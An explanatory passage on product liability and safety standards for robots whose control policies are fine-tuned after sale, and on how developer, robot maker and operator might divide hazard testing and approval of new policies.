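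A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, which includes changes by others that it authorises or consents to. A manufacturer that sends out a pooled update would therefore struggle to use this defence. One that offers fine-tuning is in a weaker position than one whose customer replaced the weights without permission, though it could argue that it consented to the training but not to the recordings used.

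The injured person must still prove that the robot was defective and caused the harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect in some circumstances. But if nobody kept the old weights or the command log, it would be hard to show that the robot had once behaved more safely.

The main robot standards do not settle the question either. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. ISO 13482, first published in 2014 and since under revision, covers personal care robots such as mobile home helpers. Both start from a risk assessment and set requirements for safety functions such as protective stops and speed limits. Fine-tuning the policy does not change these functions. A new task, such as carrying hot pans, should prompt someone to reopen the risk assessment, but if the robot starts reaching faster in an old task, the change could easily go unnoticed.

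### Dividing the work

With a service such as the Pi API, the model developer, the robot maker and the business operating the robot may be separate companies. The developer has the old and new weights. The robot maker knows how fast the arm can stop and what the safety layer measures, and the business knows where people stand and what they ask the robot to do. Unless a contract assigns the final check to one of them, each may assume another has done it.

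The robot maker seems best placed to run the hazard suite and decide whether to approve the new policy, because it can test the weights and the safety layer together. It would need the developer to keep every approved version available. The business would have to report near misses.

In a household, the maker would have to do almost all of the checking. It could let the owner start a training run but keep the old policy active until the new one passes the tests. The maker needs the new weights to run these tests, but not the recordings used for training. If the training happens on the robot itself, the owner would not have to send the maker videos of her kitchen.
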